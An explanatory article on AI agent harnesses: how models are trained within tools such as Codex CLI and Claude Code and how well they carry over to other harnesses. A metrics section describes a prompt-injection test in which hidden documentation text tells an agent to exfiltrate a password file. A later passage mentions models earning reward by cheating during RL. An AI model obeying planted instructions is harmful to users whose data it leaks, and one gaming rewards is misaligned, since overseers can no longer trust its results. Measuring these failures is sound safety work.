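# AI agent models trained for their makers' own harnesses, and how they behave in other harnesses

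## What a harness is, and how a model comes to depend on one

An AI agent is a language model running inside a harness. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, manages what it reads, limits what it may do and runs the loop that joins one step to the next. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It has no memory between calls, and it can write a request to run a command, but another program has to run it. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, gives the usual shorthand: agent = model + harness. Anthropic's glossary describes the company's own product in the same way: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

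Several companies make both a model and a harness for it. OpenAI offers GPT-5-Codex with Codex CLI, Anthropic offers Claude with Claude Code, and Cursor offers Composer with the Cursor editor. A model's native harness is the one its maker built, and a third-party harness is one that anyone else built. Some third-party harnesses are neutral, meaning their makers designed them to work with many companies' models. Portability is the share of its performance and behaviour that a model keeps when it moves from one harness to another.

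*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition with four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that can change something outside the model; active management of what the model reads; and at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates. A cap on the number of tool calls meets the last condition, but a sentence in the prompt asking the model to be careful does not. Macedo also distinguishes the agent harness from the evaluation harness, which runs an agent through a set of test tasks and grades the results. Many researchers say "scaffold" where product makers say "harness". Hugging Face uses "scaffold" for the instructions, tool descriptions and formats, and "harness" for the program that executes, but concedes that in products such as Claude Code, "harness" means everything except the model.

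### One bug fix, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, follows one request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", through the agent loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same loop in Codex CLI, with more detail on what the model receives.

Before the model sees the request, the harness assembles a prompt. It includes a system prompt, with standing instructions such as how to use tools and format answers, and tool schemas, which give each tool's name, description and argument format. Codex CLI's default command tool, for instance, is named `shell` and has a one-line description and arguments for the command, the working directory and a time limit. Codex CLI adds a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, then another naming the current directory, and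 finally the user's request.

The model can now reply with text for the user or with a tool call. In Anthropic's example, it calls the `Bash` tool with the command `npm test`. The call is only structured text, so nothing has happened on the developer's computer yet. The harness reads the call, checks it against the permission rules, runs the command and collects the output, which reports three failing tests. It then adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. Codex CLI resends the whole conversation each time, with an identifier linking each output to its call.

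On the next round, the model calls `Read` on the source file and its test file, and the harness returns their contents. On the round after that, the model calls `Edit` to change `auth.ts` and `Bash` to run the tests again, and all three pass. The model then writes a short message saying that the bug is fixed, with no tool call. The harness treats a reply without tool calls as the end of the job, and it doesn't check that the work is done unless the developer has added a check of their own.

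A harness can also end a run early. According to Anthropic's guide, a limit of two tool-using rounds would have stopped this run before the edit. If a permission rule forbids a command, the model receives a rejection instead of the output, and usually tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

On long jobs, each round lengthens the prompt, which can outgrow the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. When the conversation passes a certain length, Codex CLI replaces it with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. Harnesses differ in what they keep. Claude Code keeps the project's main instruction file but may lose instructions that the user gave only in conversation.

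So a model can receive quite different input for the same request in two harnesses. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lists system prompts, tool definitions, context management and interaction protocols as the usual differences, and warns that a model overfitted to one harness may perform much worse in another.

### How training ties a model to a harness

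A rollout is one complete run of an agent on a task, and a trajectory is the full record of that run, including every message, tool call and tool result. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways of training a coding agent, both of which use trajectories.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples. Commonly, a strong "teacher" model works through many tasks in a harness, the developers keep the runs that pass some check, and a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce the teacher's output at each step. Shen and colleagues collected their runs in SWE-agent, a harness they set up with separate tools for viewing files, editing and submitting, plus shell commands. Every example of debugging their student learned from therefore used those tools.

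Reinforcement learning (RL) has no teacher. The model attempts tasks itself, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, a system for RL inside existing coding harnesses, set out the process formally. They treat the harness $H$ as part of the environment. At step $t$ the harness turns the state of the conversation and the code, $s_t$, into the text that the model reads, $c_t = H(s_t)$. The model writes an output $a_t$, the harness carries out any tool calls in it, and the result is a new state $s_{t+1}$. When the run ends, the task's tests give a reward $r$ of 1 or 0. The model makes several attempts at each task, and each attempt gets an "advantage", its score relative to the group:

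$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \delta}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of four attempts pass, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the passing attempts get an advantage of about +1 and the failing ones about −1. Training then makes the text the model wrote in the passing attempts more likely and the text it wrote in the failing attempts less likely. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to training.

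This procedure maximises the average reward over runs generated only in $H$. A trick that works only in $H$ raises that average just as a real improvement in debugging does, so the training does not favour one over the other.

This kind of training also assigns credit coarsely. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* that GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm of this type, gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. When a model succeeds in fixing a bug, GRPO therefore reinforces the reasoning that located the bug, as well as the exact tool names the model used, the size of the chunks in which it read files, and the point at which it stopped.

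Training a model in more than one harness does not automatically separate general skill from habits that suit one harness. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which every attempt at a task succeeds in harness A and every attempt fails in harness B. If training compares attempts only within each harness, all the attempts in a group have the same score and the model learns nothing from the task. Comparing all the attempts together gives A's positive advantages and B's negative ones. But the successful attempts relied on A's tools and feedback, so the model may only learn to behave better in A.

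Training in a harness teaches general skills as well as habits. Shen and colleagues argue that a trajectory is valuable for the skills it demonstrates, such as interpreting an instruction, finding one's way around a codebase and turning an intention into code, and none of these is specific to SWE-agent. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, make the related argument that coding harnesses share much the same loop of acting and observing. On their view, a model trained in one harness is capable of working in another and lacks only familiarity with its conventions. How much worse a model performs in a new harness then depends on how far that harness departs from what is in-distribution, that is, close to what the model met in training.

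Most training keeps the harness fixed and changes the model. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a method that also changes the harness's tools while the model learns, so that training explicitly produces both a model and a harness.

### Format, procedure and runtime state

A model can depend on its harness in at least three ways, and they call for different repairs.

Dependence on *format* is dependence on how tool calls are written. For example, a model might be trained with a tool called `replace_text`, which takes a file name, the old text and the new text, and then be moved to a harness that instead offers `write_diff`, which takes a single block in a patch format. The model might find the bug but call `replace_text`, as it did in training, and get an error because the new harness has no such tool. Kim and colleagues built this situation into a simulator of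 household tasks. Moving to a drawer is `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` under one schema and `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` under another, and a call in the wrong form returns "Invalid tool format" even though the intended action is the same.

The model has the current schemas in its prompt, so it can in principle follow unfamiliar ones, but it may do so less reliably than with schemas it was trained on. Anthropic's platform documentation describes its published schemas for shell commands, file editing and a few other operations as "trained-in", meaning that the company optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use those exact signatures. Small losses of reliability matter because, as Shen and colleagues observe, a model that cannot produce valid tool calls cannot work as a coding agent, whatever its other abilities.

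A model can also depend on its training harness for *procedure*, meaning when to plan, search, edit, test and stop. Suppose the training harness ran the test suite after every edit and showed the model the result. The model learned to edit, look for failures and finish when there were none. In a harness that runs tests only on request, it edits, sees no failures because no tests have run, and finishes with the code still broken. Every tool call was valid, so no error message reveals the problem.

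Thangarajah and colleagues focus on one procedure, planning. They distinguish explicit planning, in which the model writes out a plan before acting, from implicit planning, in which the harness shapes the work turn by turn: how large the steps are, when the model moves from exploring to editing, and what happens after a failure. OpenAI, for example, advises developers who adapt their own harnesses to its Codex models to remove any instruction to announce a plan or give status updates, because such instructions can make the model stop before the work is complete. One possible cause is the stopping rule, under which the harness would treat a plan written as plain text, with no tool call, as a final answer.

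A model can depend on *runtime state*, which is the information the harness must keep from one call and send back with the next. For example, a third-party harness might delete the model's reasoning from the record to save space. If the model rules out the database as the source of a bug on its twelfth call, that conclusion is gone by the thirteenth, and the model starts investigating the database again.

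OpenAI and Anthropic both give specific instructions about what a harness should send back to the model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* advises developers to return all the reasoning items produced since the user's last message, together with the tool calls and their outputs. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* requires them to return Claude's "thinking blocks" complete and unmodified, and a harness that rebuilds the message gets an error. Other mistakes are harder to notice. Recent OpenAI models label each message as commentary or as a final answer, and if a harness drops the label, an introductory remark can be mistaken for the final answer. OpenAI's interface reference warns that dropping the label can degrade performance for GPT-5.3-Codex and later models.

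This last kind of dependence comes largely from the interface through which a company serves its model, and a programmer can satisfy it by following the documentation. Habits of format and procedure are part of the model itself, so the programmer has to either imitate the native harness's tools and instructions or train the model further. Both kinds of dependence can cause the same symptoms. A run that ends after one sentence of planning might be due to a lost label or a badly matched prompt, and a programmer can't determine which from a pass or fail result.

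### Trained there, better there, allowed elsewhere

People often treat three separate questions about a model and its native harness as one: whether the model's maker trained it in that harness, whether it performs better there, and whether it is allowed to run in other harnesses.

Outsiders mostly depend on a company's own account to know whether it trained a model in its harness. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed its RL recipe for Codex. Anthropic's remark about trained-in schemas shows that Claude practised with those tool signatures, but not that it practised inside Claude Code, since any harness can offer a tool with the same signature. Researchers can also train a model in a harness they don't own, as Du and colleagues did when they trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family inside Claude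 Code.

Testing whether a model does better in the harness it was trained in requires running the same model on the same tasks with the same settings, changing only the harness. Training in a harness is a reason to expect better performance there, but the model could still do better in a third-party harness with better tools. And if a model does best in its maker's harness, that doesn't show that training is the cause, because engineers may have fitted the prompt and tools to the model after training.

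Whether a model may run in a particular harness depends on licences, access and engineering. Hugging Face calls Claude Code and Codex tightly coupled to their providers' models, unlike harnesses such as Hermes Agent that accept any model. That describes which models fit a harness, but leaves open which harnesses a model may run in. OpenAI gives advice on adapting other harnesses, which implies that its Codex models can run outside Codex CLI. Codex CLI is also less tied to OpenAI's models than Hugging Face's description suggests, because, according to Bolin, it can send its requests to any service that implements OpenAI's Responses API, the interface it uses to query a model.

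### Pass rate and attack success rate

Pass rate is the share of tasks whose result passes the benchmark's tests. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real bug reports and fixes in open-source Python projects, an agent solves a task if the tests that used to fail now pass and no test that used to pass has broken. Researchers also call this the success rate, the solve rate or, when the agent gets one attempt per task, Pass@1. Differences between pass rates are in percentage points, so a fall from 60% to 45% is 15 points, even though the agent solves a quarter fewer tasks.

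Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the harmful outcome the tester planted or requested occurs. A lower rate is safer. In a technique called prompt injection, a tester might hide an instruction in a project's documentation telling the agent to send a password file to an outside address. If the agent sends the file in 12 of 100 runs, the ASR is 12%. The tester might instead ask openly for something harmful and count how often the agent does it.

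Both numbers measure a model and a harness together, and a low ASR has several possible causes. The model may have refused or ignored the planted instruction. It may have tried to obey but written a tool call that the harness could not parse, in which case its pass rate on ordinary work will probably also be low. Or the model may have obeyed, and the harness blocked the outgoing connection.

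## OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex and Codex CLI

OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025 as a version of GPT-5, its general-purpose model, for use in coding agents. "Codex" is also OpenAI's name for the products that run the model: a terminal program (Codex CLI), an extension for code editors, a cloud service and a code reviewer on GitHub. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) calls the model "purpose-built" for these products and recommends it only for coding tasks in "Codex or Codex-like environments".

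At first, developers couldn't run GPT-5-Codex outside Codex. Willison, in *GPT-5-Codex and upgrades to Codex*, called it "half-released" because OpenAI had not yet offered it through its API. OpenAI released it there eight days later, but only through the Responses API.

OpenAI said it trained GPT-5-Codex on tasks that included building projects from scratch, debugging, large refactors (reorganising code without changing what it does) and code review. Willison reported that the model scored 51.3% on OpenAI's own refactoring test, up from 33.9% for GPT-5. That compares two models, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the harness. Willison also passed on a reviewer's complaint that GPT-5-Codex was surprisingly bad at using the search tool in Codex CLI, its native harness.

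In its *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025), published with the model's API release, OpenAI wrote that the model was "not a drop-in replacement for GPT-5" because it needed significantly different prompting, and mostly less of it. OpenAI had trained the model to do things that developers used to request in the prompt, such as planning and deciding when to think for longer, and it warned that too many instructions could lower the quality of the work. Codex CLI's prompt for GPT-5-Codex had about 40% as many tokens as its prompt for GPT-5. OpenAI advised developers to start from a similarly short prompt and give the model only two tools, a terminal and a file editor called `apply_patch`.

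OpenAI first warned in this guide that asking the model for status updates can make it stop early. GPT-5-Codex did not write preambles (short messages telling the user what the agent is about to do), and Codex used a separate summariser to keep users informed. A third-party harness that asked every model to announce its next step could therefore work well with GPT-5 but fail partway through jobs with GPT-5-Codex, even with the same tools.

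The "drop-in" warning alone is weak evidence of dependence on a harness, because OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* gives the same warning about moving to GPT-5.5, a general model, from GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. OpenAI's advice about particular tools and message formats is more informative.

### Does a separate Codex model still exist?

OpenAI continued the line through several versions to GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026. As before, the model was available only in Codex at first and reached the API later that month, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's latest GPT-5.3-Codex and audio models now on Microsoft Foundry*.

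By then the coding model was becoming more general. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model combined the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. OpenAI merged its coding and general lines with GPT-5.4. Willison (2026) quotes Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, as saying that since then "there's no separate coding line anymore", and that OpenAI would not release GPT-5.5-Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5* notes that OpenAI also shut down an earlier Codex model in 2023 in favour of general models, then revived the name in May 2025 with codex-1, a model based on o3.

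One separate Codex model, GPT-5.3-Codex, remains available through the API. OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it would shut the model down on 1 April 2027, and it recommends GPT-6 Sol, a general model, as the replacement. The older Codex models no longer appear on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. *The Codex Model Sunset* (Vaughan, 2026) had described a timetable, ending in July, for withdrawing older models. OpenAI also offered a faster variant, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, but in May 2026 it was a research preview for some ChatGPT subscribers, with no API access.

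New users of Codex now get general models. HexDocs' *Models and Reasoning Configuration*, documentation for a third-party toolkit, includes a snapshot of the models Codex lists for API users. The ten models range from the GPT-5.6 family to the GPT-6.2 family, and none has "Codex" in its name.

OpenAI's models kept the Codex interfaces after the merger. OpenAI's *Codex Models* says that the coding capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex also power GPT-5.4. *Apply Patch*, OpenAI's current documentation for the file editor, uses GPT-6 Astra in its examples and tells developers that they don't have to describe the tool's input, because "the model knows how to construct operation objects". So a model without "Codex" in its name can also work well in Codex CLI, and the name is little guide to how it will perform in other harnesses.

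### Editing files with apply_patch

OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* is for developers who want to run a Codex model in their own harness. It covers GPT-5.3-Codex and is the best evidence of which parts of Codex CLI the model depends on, because OpenAI says in several places that a format matches the model's training. But the advice comes from the company that sells the model, and the guide gives no pass rates for harnesses that follow it or for those that don't.

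OpenAI strongly recommends using its exact implementation of `apply_patch` because the model "has been trained to excel at this diff format". A diff describes changes to a file, and this format does so without line numbers. Each line of the diff starts with a plus sign if it is new, a minus sign if it should be removed, or a space if it is context, an unchanged line that shows where the change belongs.

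In the guide's example, a web page has one button, "Click me", and the user asks for a cancel button that logs a message when someone clicks it. The model has already read the file. It then writes a patch, which looks like this with the context cut to one line on either side and `console.log` shortened to `log`:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: /app/page.tsx
@@
       <button onClick={() => log("clicked")}>Click me</button>
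+      <button onClick={() => log("cancel clicked")}>Cancel</button>
     </div>
*** End Patch
```

The harness looks for the two context lines in the file and inserts the new line between them.

Other harnesses use string replacement, in which the model gives the old text and the new text. The same edit might then be:

```
{
  "path": "/app/page.tsx",
  "old_text": "Click me</button>",
  "new_text": "Click me</button>\n    <button onClick={() => log(\"cancel clicked\")}>Cancel</button>"
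}
```

Both versions add the same button, but the model has to get different things right in each. In the patch, it must put the correct symbol at the start of every line. If it forgot the plus sign, the harness would treat the new button as context and look for a line that isn't there. In the replacement, the model must choose old text that occurs only once and repeat it in the new version. If it didn't repeat the text, the harness would delete "Click me" and the end of the first button. The model must also escape quotation marks and line breaks, as JSON, a standard data format, requires. The patch needs no escaping, and OpenAI tells the model in the tool's description not to wrap the patch in JSON.

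A model trained on thousands of examples of one of these formats has been trained to avoid the mistakes particular to that format. It can write the code for a cancel button whichever format it uses.

The example also shows how much the program that applies the patch can matter. The first button is indented four spaces in the file the model received but six in the model's patch. A harness that adopted the patch format but required exact matches would reject this edit, even though the model had used the format correctly.

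OpenAI offers the tool in two forms. The first is built into the Responses API and provides the model's edit as an object with an operation type, a file path and a diff, without the "Begin Patch" and "End Patch" lines. The second is a free-form text tool, for which the developer supplies a grammar (the rules that define a valid patch). In both cases, the developer's software has to change the files. If a patch fails, OpenAI recommends returning a "failed" status with a short explanation, such as "file not found", so that the model can try again.

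Training did not make the model use `apply_patch` for every edit, even in Codex CLI. In a note preserved in *Agent IDE*, a public copy of the Codex CLI code, a developer estimated that the model made 22% of its file edits in some other way, such as with a Python script, before a change to the prompt. The estimate came from only three test scenarios, but it suggests that an apparently trained habit in the native harness may partly result from the prompt, which developers of a third-party harness would also have to copy.

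### Commands, plans and project instructions

OpenAI recommends its own shell tool for running commands and says that the model "was primarily trained using a dedicated terminal tool". In its September 2025 prompt, OpenAI told the model to send the tool each command as a list of parts, usually beginning with `bash`. In the later guide, the tool is named `shell_command` and takes the command as a single string, which OpenAI reports gives better performance. Both documents tell the model to give the working directory as a separate argument and to avoid changing directories with `cd`. The tool also has arguments for asking to run a command outside the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex normally works.

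The planning tool, `update_plan`, takes a list of steps, each marked as pending, in progress or completed, with at most one in progress. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained GPT-5-Codex to use a planning tool throughout a job, so a harness can benefit from offering one. The later guide says `update_plan` "should be most performant" but invites developers to customise it. Its exact format seems to matter less than that of `apply_patch`.

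Even so, OpenAI gives the model instructions for using the planning tool. Its recommended prompt tells the model to skip planning for roughly the easiest quarter of tasks, never to write a single-step plan, and to account for every step before it finishes. The prompt also tells it never to end with only a plan unless the user asked for one. A developer who copied only the tool's schema would miss these instructions.

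AGENTS.md files hold a project's standing instructions to coding agents, such as which tests to run. Codex CLI looks for them in the user's Codex settings folder and in each folder from the top of the project down to the one where the agent is working. It turns each file into a separate message with the role "user", as if the person had typed it, and starts the message with a heading that names the folder. These messages come before the user's request, with the more general instructions first, and instructions from deeper folders override them. A project could set one testing command overall and a different one for its website.

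According to OpenAI, the model "has been trained to closely adhere to these instructions". It is unclear from the guide whether the model learned to obey project instructions wherever they appear, or specifically in this position and under this heading. If a harness put the same text in its system prompt, the model would obey it just as well in the first case but might obey it somewhat less in the second.

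OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that the newer GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in AGENTS.md and similar files, and that unclear or conflicting guidance in one of them may cause it to pause early. It strongly recommends that developers check these files for anything that could influence the model. A harness that loads more files than Codex CLI, or different ones, could therefore change the model's behaviour even if its tools are the same.

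When the model makes several tool calls at once, for instance to read two files, Codex CLI records all the calls and then all the results. Another harness might record each call followed by its result. The information is the same, but OpenAI found Codex CLI's order "helpful and more in-distribution". Codex CLI also adds an instruction to the system prompt for the model to decide which files it needs before it starts, and then to read them all together.

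The second convention is to limit long outputs to 10,000 tokens, which OpenAI recommends estimating by dividing the number of bytes by four. If an output is longer, the harness should keep the first and last 5,000 tokens and put a marker between them that states how many tokens it removed. For example, if a test run prints 100,000 bytes, or about 25,000 tokens, the model would receive the beginning and the end, with a note that about 15,000 tokens are missing. Keeping only the first 10,000 tokens would make the job harder for any model, because it would cut off the end of the log, where test programs often list failures. But OpenAI recommends this convention in order to match this model's training as closely as possible.

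OpenAI recommends that outside developers start with its standard prompt and add to it. The opening lines of that prompt describe the model as running "in the Codex CLI on a user's computer". OpenAI expects only small changes to a harness that already works with an earlier Codex model, but it advises larger ones if the harness's prompt and tools suit GPT-5 or another company's model.

### The phase label and encrypted compaction

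A harness can copy all of these formats and still mishandle the information it must return to the model between calls. GPT-5.3-Codex introduced a new way for this to happen. Unlike GPT-5-Codex, it can write preambles, and OpenAI tuned it to send an update every one to three steps. These updates and the final answer are both ordinary text, so the harness and the model can mistake one for the other.

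OpenAI's solution was the `phase` field, which labels a message as commentary or as a final answer. For example, the model might write "I'll check the login tests first", labelled as commentary, and call a tool to read them. If a harness saves only the text, the next request includes that message without the label showing that it wasn't a final answer. OpenAI warns that losing the label can cause "significant performance degradation", but doesn't say how much.

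In the first version of the guide, only GPT-5.3-Codex supported the field. OpenAI then added it to its general models, starting with GPT-5.4. A harness can avoid handling the field by sending the previous response's identifier, which lets OpenAI's servers restore the earlier messages with their labels. Harnesses that manage their own history have to preserve the field.

That is harder for a harness built around Chat Completions, an older OpenAI interface. Helicone, which passes requests to many companies' models, notes in its documentation that Chat Completions cannot represent the label. OpenAI has since made the newer Responses API compulsory for agents on its latest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol can call tools only through that API.

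The GPT-6.2 models add another condition. If a harness changes an earlier part of the conversation, such as an old tool call, the API drops the model's saved reasoning. OpenAI warns that answers can then get worse and that the model may use tokens repeating earlier work. This can affect harnesses that tidy up long conversations, which many might have good reasons to do.

OpenAI also has its own method of compaction. When a conversation nears the limit of the model's context window, the harness can send it to a dedicated API endpoint, `/responses/compact`, which returns a shorter conversation for the harness to use from then on. The conversation must still fit within the context window when the harness sends it. In OpenAI's sample response, the user's original request remains in plain text, next to a "compaction item" whose content is encrypted. The harness can store this item and send it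 back, but cannot read it. OpenAI also offers an automatic version, in which its servers compact the conversation once it passes a length the developer has set.

An ordinary harness compacts a conversation by asking a model to summarise it in plain language. OpenAI describes this as weaker than its own method, which it says is "integrated with the model", but its guide includes no comparison. Codex CLI supports both methods. According to *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (Vaughan, 2026), it can compact conversations on OpenAI's servers for OpenAI models, or write a summary locally, which works with any provider.

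Third-party harnesses can also call OpenAI's compaction service, so this feature ties the agent to OpenAI's API more than to Codex CLI. This matters when a user wants to change models in the middle of a job, because another company's model can't use the encrypted item and the developer can't read or translate it. In *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer called the mechanism "a platform lock-in" for anyone who discards the original conversation. Keeping a full copy avoids that, but the new model would need its own summary if the conversation no longer fits in its context window.

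### Which other tools work

Codex models can use tools that Codex CLI doesn't have. According to OpenAI, how well they use a tool depends on how closely it resembles the terminal.

Some harnesses replace terminal commands with dedicated tools, such as `list_dir` instead of `ls` for listing a folder. OpenAI says that the model can call such tools reliably, and that it gets the best results when the tool's name, arguments and output are as close as possible to those of the underlying command. In one example, a developer wants the model to use a special `git` tool, but the model keeps running git in the terminal. OpenAI made a tool that accepts the same commands as git and added a line to the prompt telling the model to use it, which "fully mitigated" the old behaviour.

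Tools with no equivalent in the terminal take more work. OpenAI's examples include web search, memory and semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than by matching words. The company has seen these tools succeed, but says it hasn't necessarily trained the model to excel at them and that they need "more tuning and experimentation". It recommends giving each tool a specific name, such as `semantic_search`, since `search` could mean several things, and explaining in the prompt when and why to use the tool, with good and bad examples.

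For this group of tools, OpenAI gives the opposite advice about output. It says the results of a semantic search should look different from those of ripgrep, the text-search program that Codex models normally use, to keep the model from "collapsing into old habits". This makes sense if the model has learned a way of working that goes with each kind of output. Familiar-looking output would then bring out the right habits when a new tool does the same job as the old one, but the wrong habits when the job is different.

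The later guide is less restrictive about tools than the one from September 2025, in which OpenAI told developers to offer only a terminal and `apply_patch`. The newer models may be more flexible, or OpenAI may have become better at adapting harnesses to them, since it says it learned from customers how to customise harnesses other than its own. The recommended prompt now tells the model to avoid the terminal whenever a dedicated tool exists, so OpenAI evidently thinks instructions can override much of what the model practised.

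Developers who would rather not experiment can copy the native harness, Codex CLI, which is open source and which OpenAI calls the best reference implementation. OpenAI suggests downloading the code and asking Codex to explain how it works. Developers can reuse the prompt, the tool schemas and the rules for cutting long outputs, or start from the whole program, as Agent IDE's developers did. The code does not include OpenAI's training data or the service that produces the encrypted compaction items.

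## Anthropic's Claude and Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent and the native harness for its Claude models. It runs the same general models that Anthropic sells through its API, not a separate coding model like OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex. Anthropic describes one of these models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as strong at fixing bugs and at working with documents, slides and spreadsheets. A developer who uses Claude in a third-party harness therefore gets the same model as Claude Code users, including any habits it picked up in training.

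### The tools Anthropic defines

Developers who use Claude through the API mostly write their own tool schemas. For a few common operations, Anthropic publishes the schema and the developer writes only the code that runs the calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* lists five of these tools: `bash` for shell commands, `text_editor` for files, `memory` for the model's own notes, and two for controlling a desktop or a browser.

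Anthropic describes these schemas as "trained-in". It says that Claude calls them more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, and recovers from errors more gracefully, but doesn't say how big the difference is. Custom schemas make up the vast majority of tool use, so they evidently work well enough to be useful, though many of those tools do jobs for which Anthropic publishes no schema.

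The text editor tool is the closest equivalent of OpenAI's `apply_patch`, but it changes existing text by replacing strings instead of applying patches. It has four commands: `view`, `create`, `insert` and `str_replace`. In the example in Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a loop in a Python file is missing a colon. Claude views the file, then calls `str_replace` with the faulty line as the old text and the corrected line as the new text.

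The old text must match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation. If it occurs more than once, Anthropic recommends an error message with the number of matches and a request for more context. Claude can then quote a longer passage.

Developers send a name and a dated version for this tool instead of a schema, which Anthropic says is "built into Claude's model and can't be modified". But the tool adds 974 tokens to a request on recent models, so the API presumably also gives the model some text about it. Anthropic tells developers to match the tool version to the model. It optimised one version for Claude Sonnet 3.7 while keeping the same capabilities as the previous version.

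Claude Code has separate tools named `Read` and `Edit`, whereas the API has one editor with `view` and `str_replace` commands. Claude could therefore have been trained on the API's schemas without being trained on Claude Code's file tools.

### Claude Code's conventions

Claude Code's designers often chose simple tools. The model finds code with two standard pattern-matching tools, glob for file names and grep for text. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, the team also tried semantic search with local vector databases, but these had problems such as outdated indexes. Plain search worked better, and other harnesses can easily copy it.

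The to-do list is more distinctive. Claude calls a tool named `TodoWrite` to list its tasks and updates the list as it works. The tool only writes the plan into the conversation, so dangquan1402 writes in *Harnesses Aren't Portable* that it "technically does nothing". Its value would come from reminding the model of the plan during a long job. dangquan1402 adds that Anthropic trained Claude to use the list this way, and that the tool would be "dead weight" for another company's model. The post gives no source for the claim about training, and the claim about other models is doubtful because OpenAI's Codex CLI has a very similar tool, `update_plan`.

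In plan mode, Claude drafts a plan before it changes anything. The user can switch it on, and an unofficial list of Claude Code's tools hosted on Mintlify includes one for entering plan mode and another for leaving it, so the model can also switch it on or off. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, uses plan mode in about 80% of his sessions, according to Traces' *Summary* of a podcast interview. But he expected it to have a "limited lifespan", because the model was learning to enter plan mode on its own and might soon not need it.

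A subagent is a separate run of the model, with its own context window, that does part of a job for the main agent. If a subagent reads forty files to find one function, the main conversation only has to hold the answer. In the interview, Cherny described how a group of agents built Claude Code's plugins feature over a weekend. One agent put the tasks on a project board and started subagents, which picked them up.

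Skills are sets of instructions for particular kinds of work, such as a team's procedure for releasing software. Anthropic explains that they all run through one existing tool, `Skill`, so a user can add a skill without adding to the model's list of tools. New tools come in through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting outside programs to an agent. The model may never have seen the schemas for these tools.

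Claude Code also adds text to the conversation during a run, such as a reminder that a file has changed since the model last read it. The Chinese-language site jixiaxue 知识库, which extracted Claude Code's prompts from the compiled program, puts these "system reminders" in a separate category. The site counts more than 110 separate pieces of text, which the harness combines according to the user's settings and environment. A developer who copied the opening system prompt into another harness would miss the reminders and would have only one of many possible versions of the prompt.

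Copying Claude Code is harder than copying Codex CLI, whose code OpenAI publishes. Much of what outsiders know about Claude Code's internals comes from a release that included a 60-megabyte file exposing its source code. Anthropic later removed the file. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026) found that Anthropic's own employees get a different version. It also discusses "anti-distillation fake tools", which appear to be decoys meant to spoil recordings of Claude Code as training data for rival models.

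### What is known about training in Claude Code

Anthropic's statements about trained-in schemas don't mention Claude Code, and its general descriptions of its training data are too broad to show whether the data includes recorded Claude Code sessions. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists software code, synthetic text, and the prompts and preference data used in RL, within a total of more than ten trillion tokens of text. If the data includes Claude Code sessions, they could fall under several of these categories.

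Cherny says more about how Anthropic fits the harness to the model than about training. "We build for the model six months from now," he says in Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*. The team looks for things that the current model does badly but that they expect a later one to do well. This could make Claude Code suit Claude very well even if Claude never trained in it. His comment about plan mode comes closest to describing training, but by "learning" he might mean that Anthropic trained the model to use this feature, or just that newer models are better at judging when to plan.

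Outside writers have made stronger claims. Liu and Hu (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training*, collect Anthropic's published figures on models that earn reward by cheating, and write that Claude Code has "necessarily gone through extensive RL training". This is very likely true of the model, but RL on coding tasks can take place in any harness. drgore, in *Anthropic bans third party auth*, argues that keeping customers inside Claude Code lets Anthropic tune future models to it. That would give Anthropic a reason to do so, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has.

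Anthropic tests its models in Claude Code. *Claude Code*, hugobowne's summary based on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the product as a major source of real-world data on alignment and the setting for several evaluations. Anthropic is therefore more likely to notice a bad habit that shows up in Claude Code than one that shows up only in someone else's harness. It could then correct the habit in the model or in the harness.

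It remains unknown whether Claude was trained inside Claude Code and, if so, for how much of its training and alongside which other harnesses. Claude Code also changes quickly. "There is no part of Claude Code that was around six months ago," Cherny says. If Anthropic trained a model in the January version, customers could be running that model by July in a harness with different prompts and tools. The model would have to cope with some changes in harness even if it were only used in Claude Code.

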